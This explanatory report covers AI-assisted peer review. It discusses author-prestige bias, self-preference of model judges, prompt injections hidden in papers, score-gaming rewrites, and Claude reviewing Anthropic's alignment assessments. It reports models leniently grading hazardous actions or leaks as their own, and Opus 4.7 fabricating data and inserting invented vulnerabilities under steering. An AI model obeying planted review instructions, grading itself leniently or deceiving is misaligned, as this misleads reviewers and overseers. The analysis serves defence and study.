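In the simulation, Li and colleagues also had a model revise rejected papers for several rounds. They noticed that many of the human-written papers that kept scoring poorly were about failures or risks, including bias audits, studies of jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety training) and analyses of why models fail. Human reviewers had given these papers average scores between 4.5 and 6.5, and ICLR had accepted several of them.

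Li and colleagues then matched each paper on limitations or risks with a paper that proposed a new method and had the same human score. GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro scored the papers on limitations or risks 0.475 points lower on average, and DeepSeek-V4-Pro scored them 0.313 points lower. These gaps are larger than most of the gaps between human-written and model-written papers. But if the comparison included the papers whose low scores had drawn attention, that selection would exaggerate the gaps.

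Li and colleagues suspect that training models to give positive responses makes them undervalue such work. A simpler possibility is that the models mark down any paper that doesn't introduce a method. Either way, a conference that let a model filter its submissions might reject some papers that warn about models.

### Famous names and universities

AI conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, but many journals don't. In the audits that follow, researchers changed only a paper's supposed author.

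Macharla Vasu, Sheth and colleagues (2025), in *Justice in Judgment*, gave 252 ICLR 2025 papers to nine models, attributing each paper to authors at eight highly ranked and eight lower-ranked universities. All nine models favoured papers attributed to the highly ranked universities, but by very different amounts. Among papers that ICLR had accepted, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite gave the higher score to the version from the highly ranked university in 25.2% of comparisons and to the version from the lower-ranked one in 7.4%. The figures were 15.3% and 6.2% for GPT-4o mini, and 1.7% and 1.1% for Llama 3.1 70B. According to one Gemini review, an affiliation with the University of Lagos "raises a flag for potential resource constraints". Every model also favoured authors listed with 100 top publications over those listed with none. The author's gender had small and inconsistent effects.

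The researchers also looked for bias that might not appear in the final scores. For the seven models with downloadable weights, they averaged all possible scores, weighting each by the probability the model gave it. By this measure, Llama 3.1 70B favoured the highly ranked university in 56.8% of comparisons and the other in 27.7%. This reveals a consistent preference, but the percentages don't show how large it is, because a 0.01-point difference counts as much as a two-point difference.

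Howell, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Prestige over merit*, measured how much an author's university, gender and race affected GPT-4o mini's assessments of papers. They attributed ten papers from the journal *PNAS* to invented authors at Harvard, Stanford and two less prestigious universities, and collected 402,500 responses. As a reviewer, the model gave papers from the less prestigious universities quality scores 0.6% lower and recommended rejecting them 7.2% of the time, compared with 6.7% for papers from Harvard and Stanford. Gender and race changed quality scores by 0.3% or less on average. The rejection rate for women relative to men was 1.6 percentage points higher at the less prestigious universities than at Harvard and Stanford. The model rarely rejected these published papers, and prestige might matter more for borderline submissions.

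In economics, Pataranutaporn and colleagues found that all four models they tested favoured prominent institutions such as MIT, and three favoured well-known authors.

Alharbi found no such effect. Qwen2.5-VL gave papers an average of 7.43 without author details, 7.44 with prestigious affiliations and 7.38 with obscure ones, and Pixtral-Large's averages differed just as little. But both models also gave similar scores to strong and weak papers. A reviewer that barely responds to a paper's quality may not respond to its author either, so the result is only weak evidence about better reviewers.

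Averages can also hide effects that vary between texts, so a small average bias doesn't guarantee that each author is treated fairly. In *Same Text, Different Filename*, Popov (2026) asked GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Sonnet 5.5 and Gemini 4 Argon to rate the writing in four of the author's own documents, changing only a name in the filename. On average, Argon scored files "from Chen" just 0.05 points below files "from Sergey" on a ten-point scale, but the Chen version scored 0.35 points lower for one document and 0.24 points higher for another. The study used only four documents, none of them a research paper, so it can't show how common such differences are in peer review.

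Prestige may matter more when a model has less to read. *Authority Bias in Conversational Search Engines for Academic Paper Recommendation* (2026) tested eight models that recommended papers from titles and abstracts. Altering only the information about authority changed 39.2% of the recommendations, usually in favour of higher prestige. The venue mattered more than the institution. A researcher who asks a chatbot what to read may therefore hear less about forum posts and technical reports, where much AI safety research appears.

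People can be far more influenced by status. Pataranutaporn and colleagues describe an experiment in which researchers invited 3,300 people to review a finance paper by a Nobel laureate and a little-known co-author. Reviewers recommended rejection in 22.6% of cases when they saw only the laureate's name, 48.2% when they saw no name and 65.4% when they saw only the co-author's. Howell and colleagues measured a university prestige effect of half a percentage point, although a university is a much weaker signal than a Nobel prize. Human bias also varies. *Bias at the Borderline* (2026) found none in discretionary decisions at one venue, which doesn't rule out bias earlier in the process. No audit here gave people and models the same papers with the same changes, so it's unclear which is more biased overall.

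Hiding the author's identity is the obvious remedy, but it can fail if the model recognises the paper. It should otherwise be easier than with a human reviewer, because the model receives only the file. GPT-4o mini could name who wrote six of the ten *PNAS* papers, apparently because its training data included preprints or press coverage. Howell and colleagues had to alter the titles and abstracts before it stopped recognising the papers.

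## Do language models judge their own output more leniently?

A model that reviews a paper may have helped to write it, or may come from the same developer as the model that did. Self-preference is a model's tendency to score its own output above what its quality warrants. Researchers who measure it call the scoring model a judge and compare its score with a reference score for the same output, ideally from independent people:

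self-preference = judge's score for its own output − reference score for that output

The reference is necessary because a raw win rate, the share of comparisons in which a judge picks its own answer over another model's, depends on both the judge's bias and the quality of its answers. If a judge picks its own answers in 70% of comparisons and experts find them better in 65%, its self-preference is 5 percentage points. If experts found them better in 80%, a judge with the same win rate would be underrating itself by 10 points. For the same reason, the high marks that GPT-5 gave its own reviews in the study by Fichtl and colleagues don't by themselves show that it was biased.

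The 5 points are a net figure, and the total error can be larger. In 1,000 comparisons, the judge's answers are better in 650 and worse in 350. It might pick its own answer in 600 of the 650 and in 100 of the 350, which makes 700 in total. That is only 50 more than the correct number, but it includes 100 errors in the judge's favor, partly offset by 50 errors against it.

### Measuring against a reference

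Panickssery and colleagues (2024) had models judge news summaries and found that GPT-4 could recognise its own summaries, and that self-recognition and self-preference were correlated. However, Chen, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond the Surface*, point out that measures of this kind use only the judge's own verdicts, so a judge that writes better text will also appear biased.

Chen and colleagues had each judge compare its own answers to everyday instructions with a second model's, in both orders because judges can favour an answer for its position. They used the combined verdicts of three other models as the reference. When Qwen2.5-72B competed with Llama-3.1-70B, the reference gave Qwen 54.5% of the wins. Qwen gave itself 52.3%, underrating itself by 2.2 points, while Llama gave Qwen 50.0%, overrating itself by 4.5. Without the reference, Qwen would have seemed to favour itself slightly,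 because it gave itself more wins than Llama gave it.

Gaps this small are hard to trust because the reference also makes mistakes. In 100 comparisons between two Llama models, it agreed with human annotators 74 times, and the overall win rates differed by 3 points.

The size of the gap also depends on how well matched the two models are. Chen and colleagues describe a judge's choice with the formula

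P(judge picks its own answer) = σ(d + b)

where d is the quality advantage of the judge's answer, b is the judge's bias, and σ is an S-shaped function that turns any number into a probability. An unbiased judge has b = 0. If d is the same for every question in the example above, 65% corresponds to d = 0.62 and 70% to d + b = 0.85, so b is 0.23. That same bias would add 5.7 points between evenly matched models, but only 1 point if the judge's answers were better 95% of the time. A small gap can therefore come from a one-sided contest as well as from a fair judge.

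### Separating self-bias from family bias

When judges give scores instead of picking winners, subtracting the reference score is not enough, because a judge that adds a point to everyone's work would appear to favour its own. Spiliopoulou, Fogliato and colleagues (2025), in *Play Favorites*, handle this with a regression, a statistical model that estimates several influences on a score at once. Leaving out a term for the aspect of quality being scored, it is:

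judge's score = constant + leniency + β × human score + γ (if the judge wrote the text) + λ (if a relative wrote it) + error

Leniency is how generous the judge is to everyone, and β is how closely its scores follow human scores. Self-bias, γ, is the difference that remains after accounting for both when the judge scores its own text. Family bias, λ, is the equivalent for text by another model in the judge's family, so it is the relevant measure for a same-family reviewer. In one of the paper's simulated examples, β is 0.8 and γ is 0.25. If people score two texts at 0.5, one by the judge and one by another model, the judge gives its own text 0.65 and the other 0.4.

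Spiliopoulou and colleagues collected answers and summaries from nine models for 596 prompts, 5,364 texts in all. Three trained people and all nine models scored each text on up to six qualities, such as completeness and factual correctness. The GPT models and Claude 3.5 Sonnet favoured their own texts. Two older Claude models showed almost no self-bias, and Llama 3 8B scored its own texts more harshly. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet also favoured texts by other models in the same family.

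The human scores are not a very reliable reference. All three raters gave the same score 81% of the time, but most texts scored highly, so much of that agreement could be chance. A measure that corrects for this, on which 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no more than chance, averaged only 0.28. Noise in the human scores can create apparent self-bias. If a model writes better texts than other models and the human scores only partly capture the difference, the regression will attribute some of the remaining difference to γ. GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet were among the strongest models in the test, so their estimates of self-bias may be somewhat too high.

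### A weak judge can look like a biased one

Chen and colleagues found much more self-preference in small models. Qwen2.5-0.5B overrated its own answers against Llama-3.1-70B's by 41.7 percentage points, while Qwen2.5-14B did so by only 2.1. But a judge that can't tell good answers from bad ones will pick its own about half the time. If its answers are better in only 8% of comparisons, this guessing will look like a self-preference of 42 points.

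Roytburg, Bozoukov and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?*, tested for this. They measured how often a judge picked its own answer when that answer was wrong or inferior, and how often it picked an equally wrong or inferior answer from another model put in its place. In the example of 1,000 comparisons, the judge picked its own answer in 100 of the 350 cases where it was worse. If it also picked the other model's answer in 80 of those 350 cases, only 20 of the 100 mistaken picks would be due to the answer being its own.

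The table shows some of their results for AlpacaEval, the collection of everyday instructions that Chen and colleagues also used. The last column shows how much the judge's probability of picking an inferior answer rises when the answer is its own.

| Judge | Probability of picking its own inferior answer | Extra probability because it is its own |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-0.5B | 49.8% | −0.2 points |
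| Qwen2.5-3B | 41.4% | −2.3 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 37.6% | 4.9 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.9% | 9.2 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 22.3% | 11.9 |
| Gemma 2 9B | 43.5% | 22.9 |

The smallest Qwen model chose almost at random, and it treated other models' inferior answers the same way as its own. The correction also reverses the trend with model size. Larger Qwen models picked inferior answers less often, but when they did, the choice depended more on the answer being their own. The earlier figures are therefore not evidence that self-preference disappears as models improve.

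Roytburg and colleagues repeated the experiments of four earlier studies, including the one by Panickssery and colleagues. After the correction, about half of the results were no longer statistically significant, and 44% showed no self-preference or the reverse. The paper's introduction attributes 89.6% of the measured self-preference to uncertain judges, but its abstract uses the same figure for the share covered by the results that remained significant. The results for individual judges are therefore safer to rely on. They show that many reports of self-preference were exaggerated, though the effect is real for some models.

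Most of these judges are small or old by current standards. They judged short answers, translations and summaries, and none of them reviewed a research paper.

### Recognition, labels and shared errors

A language model could judge its own text leniently because it recognises the text, because someone has told it who wrote the text, or because it applies the same standards and makes the same errors as it did when writing. These causes can occur together, but each needs a different test.

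Recognition depends on the text itself, so hiding the author's name doesn't prevent it. If a judge responds to its own style, rewriting the text should help. When Chen and colleagues had another model rewrite both competitors' answers in one lively style, the self-preference of a version of Llama-3.1-8B fell from 18.7 to 7.2 points. They checked that the content barely changed. But the rewriting may have brought the two sets of answers closer in quality by improving the prose, and that alone would lower the figure for a judge that was mostly guessing. A judge may also favour its own style without recognising it as its own. Khullar, Hopkins and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Attribution Bias*, cite research suggesting that models score text higher when its wording is predictable to them, as their own wording always is. A related model's wording may be fairly predictable to them too.

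A label saying who wrote a paper can affect the model's verdict, whether or not the label is true. Researchers can test this by changing only the author's name, as in the audits of famous universities.

Shared errors can affect a review even when the reviewer doesn't recognize the text as its own and isn't told who wrote it. A model that wrongly believes a statistical method is valid will use it in a paper and then approve it in a review. It would approve the same mistake in someone else's paper, so the check by Roytburg and colleagues rightly doesn't count this as self-preference. But the review still misleads an area chair who relies on it. For a same-family reviewer, this may be the most serious of the three problems, and tests that only change the author's name can't detect it.

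### When the conversation implies who the author is

Khullar and colleagues found that a judge's ratings depend heavily on how it learns that it is the author. They had ten models from the Claude, Gemini, GPT and related lines rate work such as code and the actions of an AI assistant. The work appeared in a new conversation as material from the user, in the judge's own earlier reply, or in the same reply as the rating. The researchers also tried telling the judge that it was the author.

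Telling the judge that the work was its own had little effect, but placing the work in the judge's own part of the conversation often had a large one. In the code test, a judge in a new conversation rated a working solution above a failing one 99% of the time. This fell to 92% when the code was in the judge's earlier reply and 89% when the judge rated it in the same reply. The judges raised their ratings mainly for failing code, so they became worse at catching it. In one safety test, a judge became five times as likely to approve a hazardous code change.

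Claude Opus 4 sometimes rated the risk of a confidential document leak at 9 or 10 out of 10 in a new conversation, but at 0 when the leak appeared as its own action. Changes in the opposite direction were five to ten times rarer. Letting the judge reason for longer didn't reliably help.

The effect was strongest when the judge had actually produced the work, and much weaker or absent when another model or a person had. Developers often test judges on a fixed set of examples from other sources, which would miss much of the problem. Khullar and colleagues didn't test research papers, but a researcher who drafts a paper with a chatbot and then asks for a review in the same conversation creates the same situation. It would be wise to ask for the review in a new conversation.

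### Anthropic's test of Claude

Anthropic uses Claude models to grade the behaviour of new Claude models. A grader that recognises a model as Claude might, deliberately or not, grade it more leniently, which could distort Anthropic's safety results. Anthropic's *System Card* for Claude Mythos Preview (April 2026) describes a test for this favouritism.

The test uses transcripts of an AI agent at work. In some, the agent does something unacceptable, such as giving itself extra permissions or misleading the user. A Claude model scores how safe the behaviour is on a ten-point scale. Its instructions attribute the transcript to Claude in one condition and to another leading model in the second. Anthropic then subtracts one score from the other. The test has four variants, and some of the instructions remind the grader that it is Claude itself.

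The transcripts actually came from a small Claude model that was not one of the graders, which Anthropic chose so that no grader would be judging its own work. The test therefore measures the effect of a label, although Anthropic's *System Card* (September 2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 calls the result "self-recognition bias". Anthropic ran the test on Mythos 5.1, which is the same model as Fable 5.1 but with different safeguards.

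| Grader | Leniency when told that Claude was the author |
|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Measurable, especially when reminded that it is Claude |
| Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 | Less than 0.2 points |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | Noticeable in three of four variants |
| Claude Mythos Preview, earlier version | Less than 0.1 points, not distinguishable from zero |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Present |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Clear, about 0.1 points |

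According to Anthropic, Mythos 5.1 is the first model since Opus 4.7 with a clear bias. "Clear" presumably means unlikely to be due to chance, since the April card called gaps of up to 0.2 points "very marginal". The bias hasn't declined steadily from one model to the next, so a developer has to repeat the test for each new grader.

The 0.1 points may also not apply to the next model, which Anthropic announced on 9 November in *Claude Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2* (2026). Mowshowitz's review of its system card, *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), has a section on "self-serving bias", but this may be a different measure. In the September card, that term covers any unprompted favouritism towards the model itself or its developer, and Anthropic measures it separately from the grading test.

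### What an average of 0.1 points can hide

If Mythos 5.1 raised every score by 0.1, the bias would hardly matter. But the average would also be 0.1 if one score in 50 rose by 5 points and the rest stayed the same. In 1,000 transcripts of bad behaviour, 20 would then look far safer than they were. The extreme reversals that Khullar and colleagues observed make such a pattern plausible, although they came from a different kind of test. Opposite changes can also cancel out, as they largely did in Popov's test of filenames. If a grader is 3 points more lenient on a tenth of the transcripts and 2 points harsher on another tenth, the average is again 0.1. To rule out these possibilities, Anthropic would need to publish the distribution of the differences as well as their average.

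Even a small change in a score matters when the score determines whether a person reads the transcript. For Mythos Preview, Anthropic had Claude Sonnet 4.6 grade 1,000 transcripts for signs that the model was refusing or deliberately doing badly on tests of dangerous abilities. A researcher read only those that scored above 1 out of 10 for deliberate underperformance or above 3 for anything else concerning. Twenty transcripts exceeded a cutoff, and one contained a genuine case. If leniency had lowered that transcript's scores just enough to miss both cutoffs, nobody would have read it.

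The comparison also lacks a neutral condition, in which the grader learns nothing about the author. Without one, the gap could arise because Claude is lenient towards Claude, harsh towards other companies' models, or both. Only leniency would make Anthropic's own results look too good, though harshness would still distort comparisons with competitors.

The test's largest gap is in detecting causes of bias other than the label. Every transcript comes from the same small model, and the grader sees it as material to assess rather than as its own earlier reply. The test therefore can't detect most of the effect that Khullar and colleagues found, which depended on the judge having produced the work. It can't detect shared errors at all. If Claude fails to see that an action is dangerous, it will give the transcript the same high score under both names, and the measured bias will be zero. Finding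 such errors requires a reference score from outside the Claude family, preferably from people who have examined the same transcripts.

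## Can a paper influence the model that reviews it?

Authors can influence a model's review by hiding instructions in the paper, or by rewording the paper until a model gives it a higher score. Conferences treat hidden instructions as misconduct but generally allow rewording. Rewording may be the harder problem, because software can find hidden text but can't easily tell whether rewording made a paper clearer or just more flattering.

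### Why a model may follow instructions in a paper

When a reviewer attaches a paper to a chatbot request, the model receives both as text. Developers train models to follow the user's request and treat the attached document as material to review, but models don't always distinguish between the two. If a sentence in the paper is worded as an instruction, the model may follow it. This is called prompt injection, and it can work even if the reviewer never sees the sentence, because software usually extracts all the text in a PDF, including text too faint or small for a person to notice.

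Hidden instructions were used to manipulate language models before they appeared in peer review. *Hidden Prompts in Manuscripts Exploit AI-Assisted Peer Review* (Lin, 2025) traces the technique's prominence to March 2023, when the computer scientist Arvind Narayanan showed that hidden text on a web page could make Microsoft's Bing chatbot give false information. Job applicants later hid instructions in their résumés to influence screening software. ICML's hidden-phrase test for reviewers relied on the same weakness.

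### The hidden instructions of 2025

In July 2025, Nikkei Asia's *'Positive review only'* reported that 17 preprints on arXiv contained hidden instructions asking AI tools for favourable reviews. Their lead authors worked at 14 institutions in eight countries, including Waseda University in Japan, KAIST in South Korea, Peking University, the National University of Singapore, the University of Washington and Columbia University. *Nature* separately found 18 such preprints and counted 44 institutions in 11 countries, according to Smithsonian magazine's *Some Researchers Are Hiding Secret Messages in Their Papers*. *Nature*'s institution count is probably higher mainly because it wasn't limited to lead authors.

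Lin found 18 papers with hidden instructions for AI reviewers. The instructions in ten were to write a positive review, in three to recommend acceptance, and in two to do both. The other three contained an outline for the whole review, with major strengths to praise and trivial weaknesses to mention. Many of the instructions had nearly identical wording, which suggests that authors copied the idea from each other. It may have come from a November 2024 social media post in which an Nvidia researcher suggested hiding guidance for models in papers.

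The true number was probably higher, because Lin could find only instructions that were still in the preprints. Conference submissions are often private, so authors could have hidden an instruction in the submitted version and removed it before posting the preprint.

A Waseda professor who co-authored one of the papers told Nikkei Asia that the text was a counter to "lazy reviewers" who use AI even though many conferences forbid it. Lin rejects this defence because a real trap would use a neutral or absurd instruction, whereas these instructions all benefited the authors. They would also have revealed little about who had used a model, because a favourable review looks much the same whether a person or a model wrote it.

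A KAIST co-author called the practice inappropriate and said that their paper, due to appear at ICML that month, would be withdrawn. ICML learned of the problem only after choosing its papers, then found a handful of cases among those it had accepted. ICML's *Publication Ethics* calls such text misconduct even though reviewers weren't allowed to use models that year. It compares the text to offering a bribe, which is wrong even if the reviewer isn't supposed to accept it. The organisers reported the cases to ICML's oversight committee and board but didn't reject the papers, because the conference was about a week away and authors had probably booked travel. ICML's *Peer-review Ethics* now explicitly forbids prompt injection.

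### How much hidden instructions change a review

The simplest hidden instructions probably had little effect. *Publish to Perish* (2025) tested one from the preprints and found that the model still listed weaknesses and gave a very high rating with or without the instruction. Zhu and colleagues hid a similar instruction in their 1,441 conference papers. GPT-5-mini's average score rose by only about 0.35 points, and the topics it praised and criticised hardly changed. Repeating the instruction or moving it within the paper made little difference.

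Instructions written for a specific part of the review form were much more effective. One made GPT-5-mini give the maximum score of 10 in 30% of cases, although it had never given a 10 without such an instruction. Another made it list only one weakness, also in 30% of cases. The older GPT-4o-mini complied more often, in about 57% of cases for the score and 81% for the weaknesses. Even with the newer model, a 30% chance of a perfect score could tempt an author who expects a rejection.

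The 98.6% success rate that Lin gives for hidden instructions appears to be the rate at which Rao and colleagues got models to insert a harmless citation that would reveal that a model had been used. A model that adds such a citation may still refuse to praise a bad paper. The reviewer's request also matters, since hidden instructions had no effect in Lin's tests when the reviewer explicitly asked for criticism.

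*The Emerging AI Paper-Review Arms Race* (Wang, Li and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 230 publications and institutional records, reports that some reviewing models remain highly vulnerable to influence from the papers they review, while others are considerably more resistant. A result for one model, or one way of prompting it, may therefore not hold for another.

Conferences can also filter papers before any model reads them. Lin recommends comparing the text that software extracts from a PDF with the text that a character-recognition program reads from an image of each page. Words that appear only in the extracted text are probably hidden. This check would miss altered figures, which alone changed the scores in a test that Wang and colleagues describe. They also describe a warning prompt that detected many fixed instructions but became less effective once the attacker could adapt to it.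 There is little evidence from live conferences on how authors respond to such defences.

The Transmitter reports that NeurIPS organisers have hidden their own text in papers to catch reviewers who use models. Someone who finds a hidden instruction therefore has to establish who put it there before treating it as proof of misconduct.

### Revising a paper until a model is satisfied

An author can repeatedly ask a model for a review and revise the paper before submitting it. ICML offered authors automated feedback before its 2026 deadline.

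Suppose a paper presents a way to detect deceptive answers, and the reviewing model objects that the method was tested on only one AI system. The authors could test more systems, which would strengthen the evidence, or state clearly that the method may not work on others, which would give readers a more accurate picture. They could also present the single system as a deliberately focused case study, which might satisfy the model without telling readers anything new. Wang and colleagues similarly consider a revision legitimate if it improves the work or makes it easier to assess, and manipulative if it changes the reviewer's judgment without changing what the evidence supports.

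In *No Hidden Prompts Needed!*, Yang, Sha and colleagues (2026) tried to measure how much the second kind of revision can raise a paper's review scores. An automated system rewrote the presentation of recent preprints on machine learning, computer vision and language processing, leaving the experiments, figures, equations, proofs and numerical results unchanged. It revised each paper for up to eight rounds, using a reviewing model's comments to decide what to change and keeping a new version only if its reviews improved. The average score rose by 1.21 points out of 10, and 75.1% of papers gained at least one point. GPT-5-mini was harder to influence than the two Claude models, with an average gain of 0.91 points.

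On a smaller set of papers, they compared their system with simpler ways of revising.

| Method | Gain with Claude Sonnet 4 | Gain with Claude Sonnet 4.5 |
|---|---|---|
| One rewrite of the whole paper | 0.33 | 0.25 |
| Repeated rewriting of the abstract only | 0.46 | 0.27 |
| Repeated revision with no aim of gaming the reviewer | 0.90 | 0.55 |
| Repeated rewriting designed to raise the score | 1.53 | 1.02 |

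Ordinary repeated revision produced more than half of the gain that deliberate gaming did, so an author who keeps addressing a model's comments may raise the score a good deal without meaning to manipulate it. Some of this gain may come from real improvements in clarity. But Yang and colleagues found that changing how a paper presented its contribution raised scores more than polishing its sentences, so clearer prose is unlikely to explain all of it.

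In one example, a paper's score rose from 3 to 6 after a rewrite. The model's first review listed six weaknesses, including the use of only two datasets. Its new review described the same two datasets as a strength. It omitted three of the six weaknesses and described the other three more mildly, although the rewrite had fixed none of them.

The effect has limits. Attempts to explain away a weakness made the model's criticism harsher in 31.6% of rounds, and the scores of papers with real gaps in their experiments usually stopped rising at about 5.0 to 5.5. The models evidently still responded to the evidence, though less than they should have.

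### Small rewrites and lucky scores

Changing only a paper's abstract can influence the model that reviews it. *Gaming AI-Assisted Peer Reviews Poses New Risks to the Scientific Community* tested three ways of rewriting the abstracts of 80 rejected conference papers, half of them written by AI. The first preserved the abstract's meaning, the second produced a new abstract from a summary of the paper, and the third exaggerated the paper's claims. The study collected eight reviews of each version and counted a rewrite as successful if the average score rose by a statistically significant amount.

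About 38% of papers met this standard with the best of their three rewrites. Their scores rose by an average of 1.31 points with Gemini 3 Flash and 0.88 with GPT 5.4 Mini. These averages exclude papers for which the method failed, so the typical gain was smaller. The study also reports that more than 60% of papers scored higher with their best rewrite, but this is weak evidence because even if rewriting had no effect, at least one of three rewrites would beat the original by chance for up to 75% of papers. Chance alone can't explain the 38%, because three tests at the 5% level would produce a false success for at most 15% of papers.

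The models raised their scores for soundness and contribution more than their scores for presentation, although only the abstract had changed. The method worked less often on 20 published papers from *Nature Communications*, perhaps because the abstract is a smaller part of those longer papers. It might work better on models that screen literature, which are often given little besides the abstract, but the study didn't test this.

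*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* had a GPT model rewrite each of 60 ICLR papers once, without human supervision, for about $0.25 per paper. Review scores rose by an average of 0.45 points across 24 combinations of prompts and models. Most changes were stylistic, but some added interpretations that the experiments didn't support. Authors who submit such a rewrite without reading it may therefore get a higher score for a less accurate paper.

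### Does a higher score mean a better paper?

Some developers of revision tools treat rising review scores as evidence of better papers. In *AppliedScientist* (2026), an AI agent revised human-written papers in response to a reviewing model. The model's average score rose from 5.37 for the originals to 6.53 for the best version of each. An automated reviewer that played no part in the revision also gave later versions higher scores. *AppliedScientist* concludes that the gains were genuine and didn't come from tailoring the papers to one reviewer.

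The second reviewer helps rule out a quirk of the first, but not a weakness that both share. In the abstract study, rewrites designed for one model also raised scores from other models, including models from another developer. They succeeded less often on those models, but raised scores by about as much when they did. Choosing the best version of each paper also favours versions that scored higher by chance.

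The same problem affects *AiraXiv* (2026), which describes a platform where AI reviews papers and authors can post improved versions. Resubmitted papers generally had higher median scores, which the study takes as a sign that authors had used the feedback to improve their work. They may well have, but the scores don't show whether the work itself improved or only its presentation. Wang and colleagues also cite a study in which repeatedly revising papers for a model reviewer didn't consistently raise their scores.

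To tell the difference, researchers could ask experts to compare the original and revised papers without knowing which is which. They could also test whether a model's score falls when a paper gets worse. In one such experiment, Wang and colleagues made 931 altered versions of 133 accepted papers. In 391 of them, the change undermined the support for an important claim, and in the rest it was harmless. The automated reviewers' scores didn't differ significantly between the two groups. Models' reviews can mention many planted errors, but this result suggests that such errors may have little influence on the score.

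### When many reviewers use the same few models

A conference can cope with one reviewer who is easily impressed if the others aren't impressed by the same things. Suppose a certain kind of rewrite misleads any one model on 30% of papers. If three reviewers use models with unrelated weaknesses, it will mislead all three on 2.7% of papers (0.3 × 0.3 × 0.3). If they all use the same model, and it makes the same mistake each time, it will mislead all three on 30%.

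Ordinary errors add up in a similar way. If *n* reviews are equally accurate and their errors have a correlation of *r*, their average is only as reliable as that of

n / (1 + (n − 1)r)

independent reviews. With a correlation of 0.5, three reviews are worth 1.5 independent ones and ten are worth about 1.8. No number of reviews would be worth more than two.

*Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* provides some evidence that models agree too much. In its test on 60 papers, different models' scores had a correlation of 0.49 with each other but only 0.15 with human scores. The models also repeated themselves, with one stock phrase appearing in Claude's reviews of 21.7% of the papers, while the most common phrases in human reviews appeared for less than 1%. The correlation of 0.49 can't be used directly in the formula, because some of the agreement may reflect real differences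 between papers. The difference was much smaller among actual ICLR 2026 reviews, where the text of fully AI-generated reviews of different papers was only slightly more alike than that of other reviews. Reviewers there used various models and prompts, which probably added some variety.

The study also found that human scores predicted ICLR's decisions better than the scores in AI-generated reviews did. This comparison is somewhat unfair to the models. A paper had about four reviews on average, and most reviews weren't AI-generated, so the study was often comparing the average of several human scores with a single AI score. The decision-makers had also seen all of these scores.

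Human reviewers are also biased and inconsistent, but *Stop Automating Peer Review Without Rigorous Evaluation* argues that their errors partly cancel out because different reviewers make different ones, and that a trick that works on one person may not work on the next. This is largely right, although people do share some biases, such as a preference for famous authors. A weakness in a shared model can affect thousands of decisions until the developer fixes it, but the fix then helps every reviewer who uses that model.

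Reviewers' choices of model are already fairly concentrated. Based on the shares ICML's reviewers reported for ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, two randomly chosen users would have about a 36% chance of using the same company's model. An official system gives every paper to the same model, as AAAI-26 did with GPT-5. Keeping the model secret would help only partly, because rewrites designed for one model often work on others.

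Widespread gaming would also hurt authors who don't take part. If most papers at a conference gained half a point from rewriting, the acceptance threshold would rise, and a paper that wasn't rewritten could fall below it. Authors with more money could afford more attempts. In one case from the abstract study, spending about 17 times as much added roughly another point to a paper's score. Papers might also become more alike, since the 60 rewritten ICLR papers resembled each other more than the originals had.

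## What happens when a model reviews its maker's safety report?

When Anthropic has a Claude model review the alignment assessment in one of its system cards, Anthropic chooses the reviewer, writes its instructions and decides whether anyone reads the review. Researchers who submit a paper to a conference control none of these, even if they revise the paper until a model likes it. The table of contents of the Claude Opus 4.6 card, from February 2026, lists no such review. The card for Opus 4.7, from April, has a section called "Claude's review of this assessment", and so do the cards for Opus 4.8 and for Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1.

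These sections are the clearest documented examples of a model checking safety claims about a closely related model, because Anthropic published its question, the model's answer and its own reply.

### How the review works

Anthropic staff gave Claude Mythos Preview a near-final draft of the alignment section of the Opus 4.8 card to review. The model could read many of Anthropic's internal Slack channels, which held the vast majority of the staff's discussion of the alignment assessment. It could also direct subagents, extra model instances that each handle a narrower part of the job. In the card, Anthropic calls the review an "experimental source of additional assurance" about the assessment's accuracy and completeness.

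Anthropic asked the model to compare the draft with the state of internal discussions and look for material misrepresentations, missing concerns and other important shortcomings, ignoring typos. It added that it preferred to be as transparent as possible without revealing competitively sensitive information, drawing attention to ways of misusing the model, or publishing claims it couldn't stand behind. The model then had to write a short summary of its opinion that Anthropic could publish under the same constraints.

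Anthropic publishes only this summary, so readers don't see any longer analysis the model produced or anything it left out as sensitive.

| Model assessed | Reviewer | Verdict on the draft | Main reservation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | Mythos Preview | "a fair summary" | Time pressure and thin evidence from internal use |
| Opus 4.8 | Mythos Preview | "broadly accurate and candid" | No test aimed at training-gaming |
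| Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 | Mythos 5 | "accurate and unusually candid" | Several omissions |

In each case the reviewer was a different Claude model from the one under assessment, so these are same-family reviews and not self-reviews.

### Opus 4.7: hurried work and thin evidence

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026 but decided not to make it generally available. Nine days later it released Opus 4.7 with a 232-page system card. A commentary published the same day, *Mythos Co-evaluated Opus 4.7* (2026), quotes much of Mythos Preview's review.

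Mythos Preview listed the three concerns that had received the most attention inside Anthropic and confirmed that the draft disclosed all of them. The first was evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested. Opus 4.7 mentioned the possibility of a test more often than earlier models, although Anthropic didn't believe it had become better at recognising tests. The second was that it did worse on some kinds of misuse. The third was that it became more deceptive when researchers directly altered its internal activity to suppress its sense of being tested. In some of these runs it fabricated data, claimed to be human, or inserted invented vulnerabilities into code after failing to find real ones. Anthropic described the effect as modest overall, though slightly larger than in previous models.

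The review also included reservations. It described some bullet points in the summary as "milder" than the detailed sections beneath them, or than the words researchers had used during the work. The team had put the assessment together under "real time pressure" and would have liked more time to explain the evaluation-awareness results. Anthropic also had less evidence from internal use of Opus 4.7 than it had for some earlier models. Mythos Preview advised readers to weigh the conclusions with these limits in mind. natural20's *So Anthropic just launched Opus 4.7* quotes the start of Anthropic's reply, in which the company broadly agrees.

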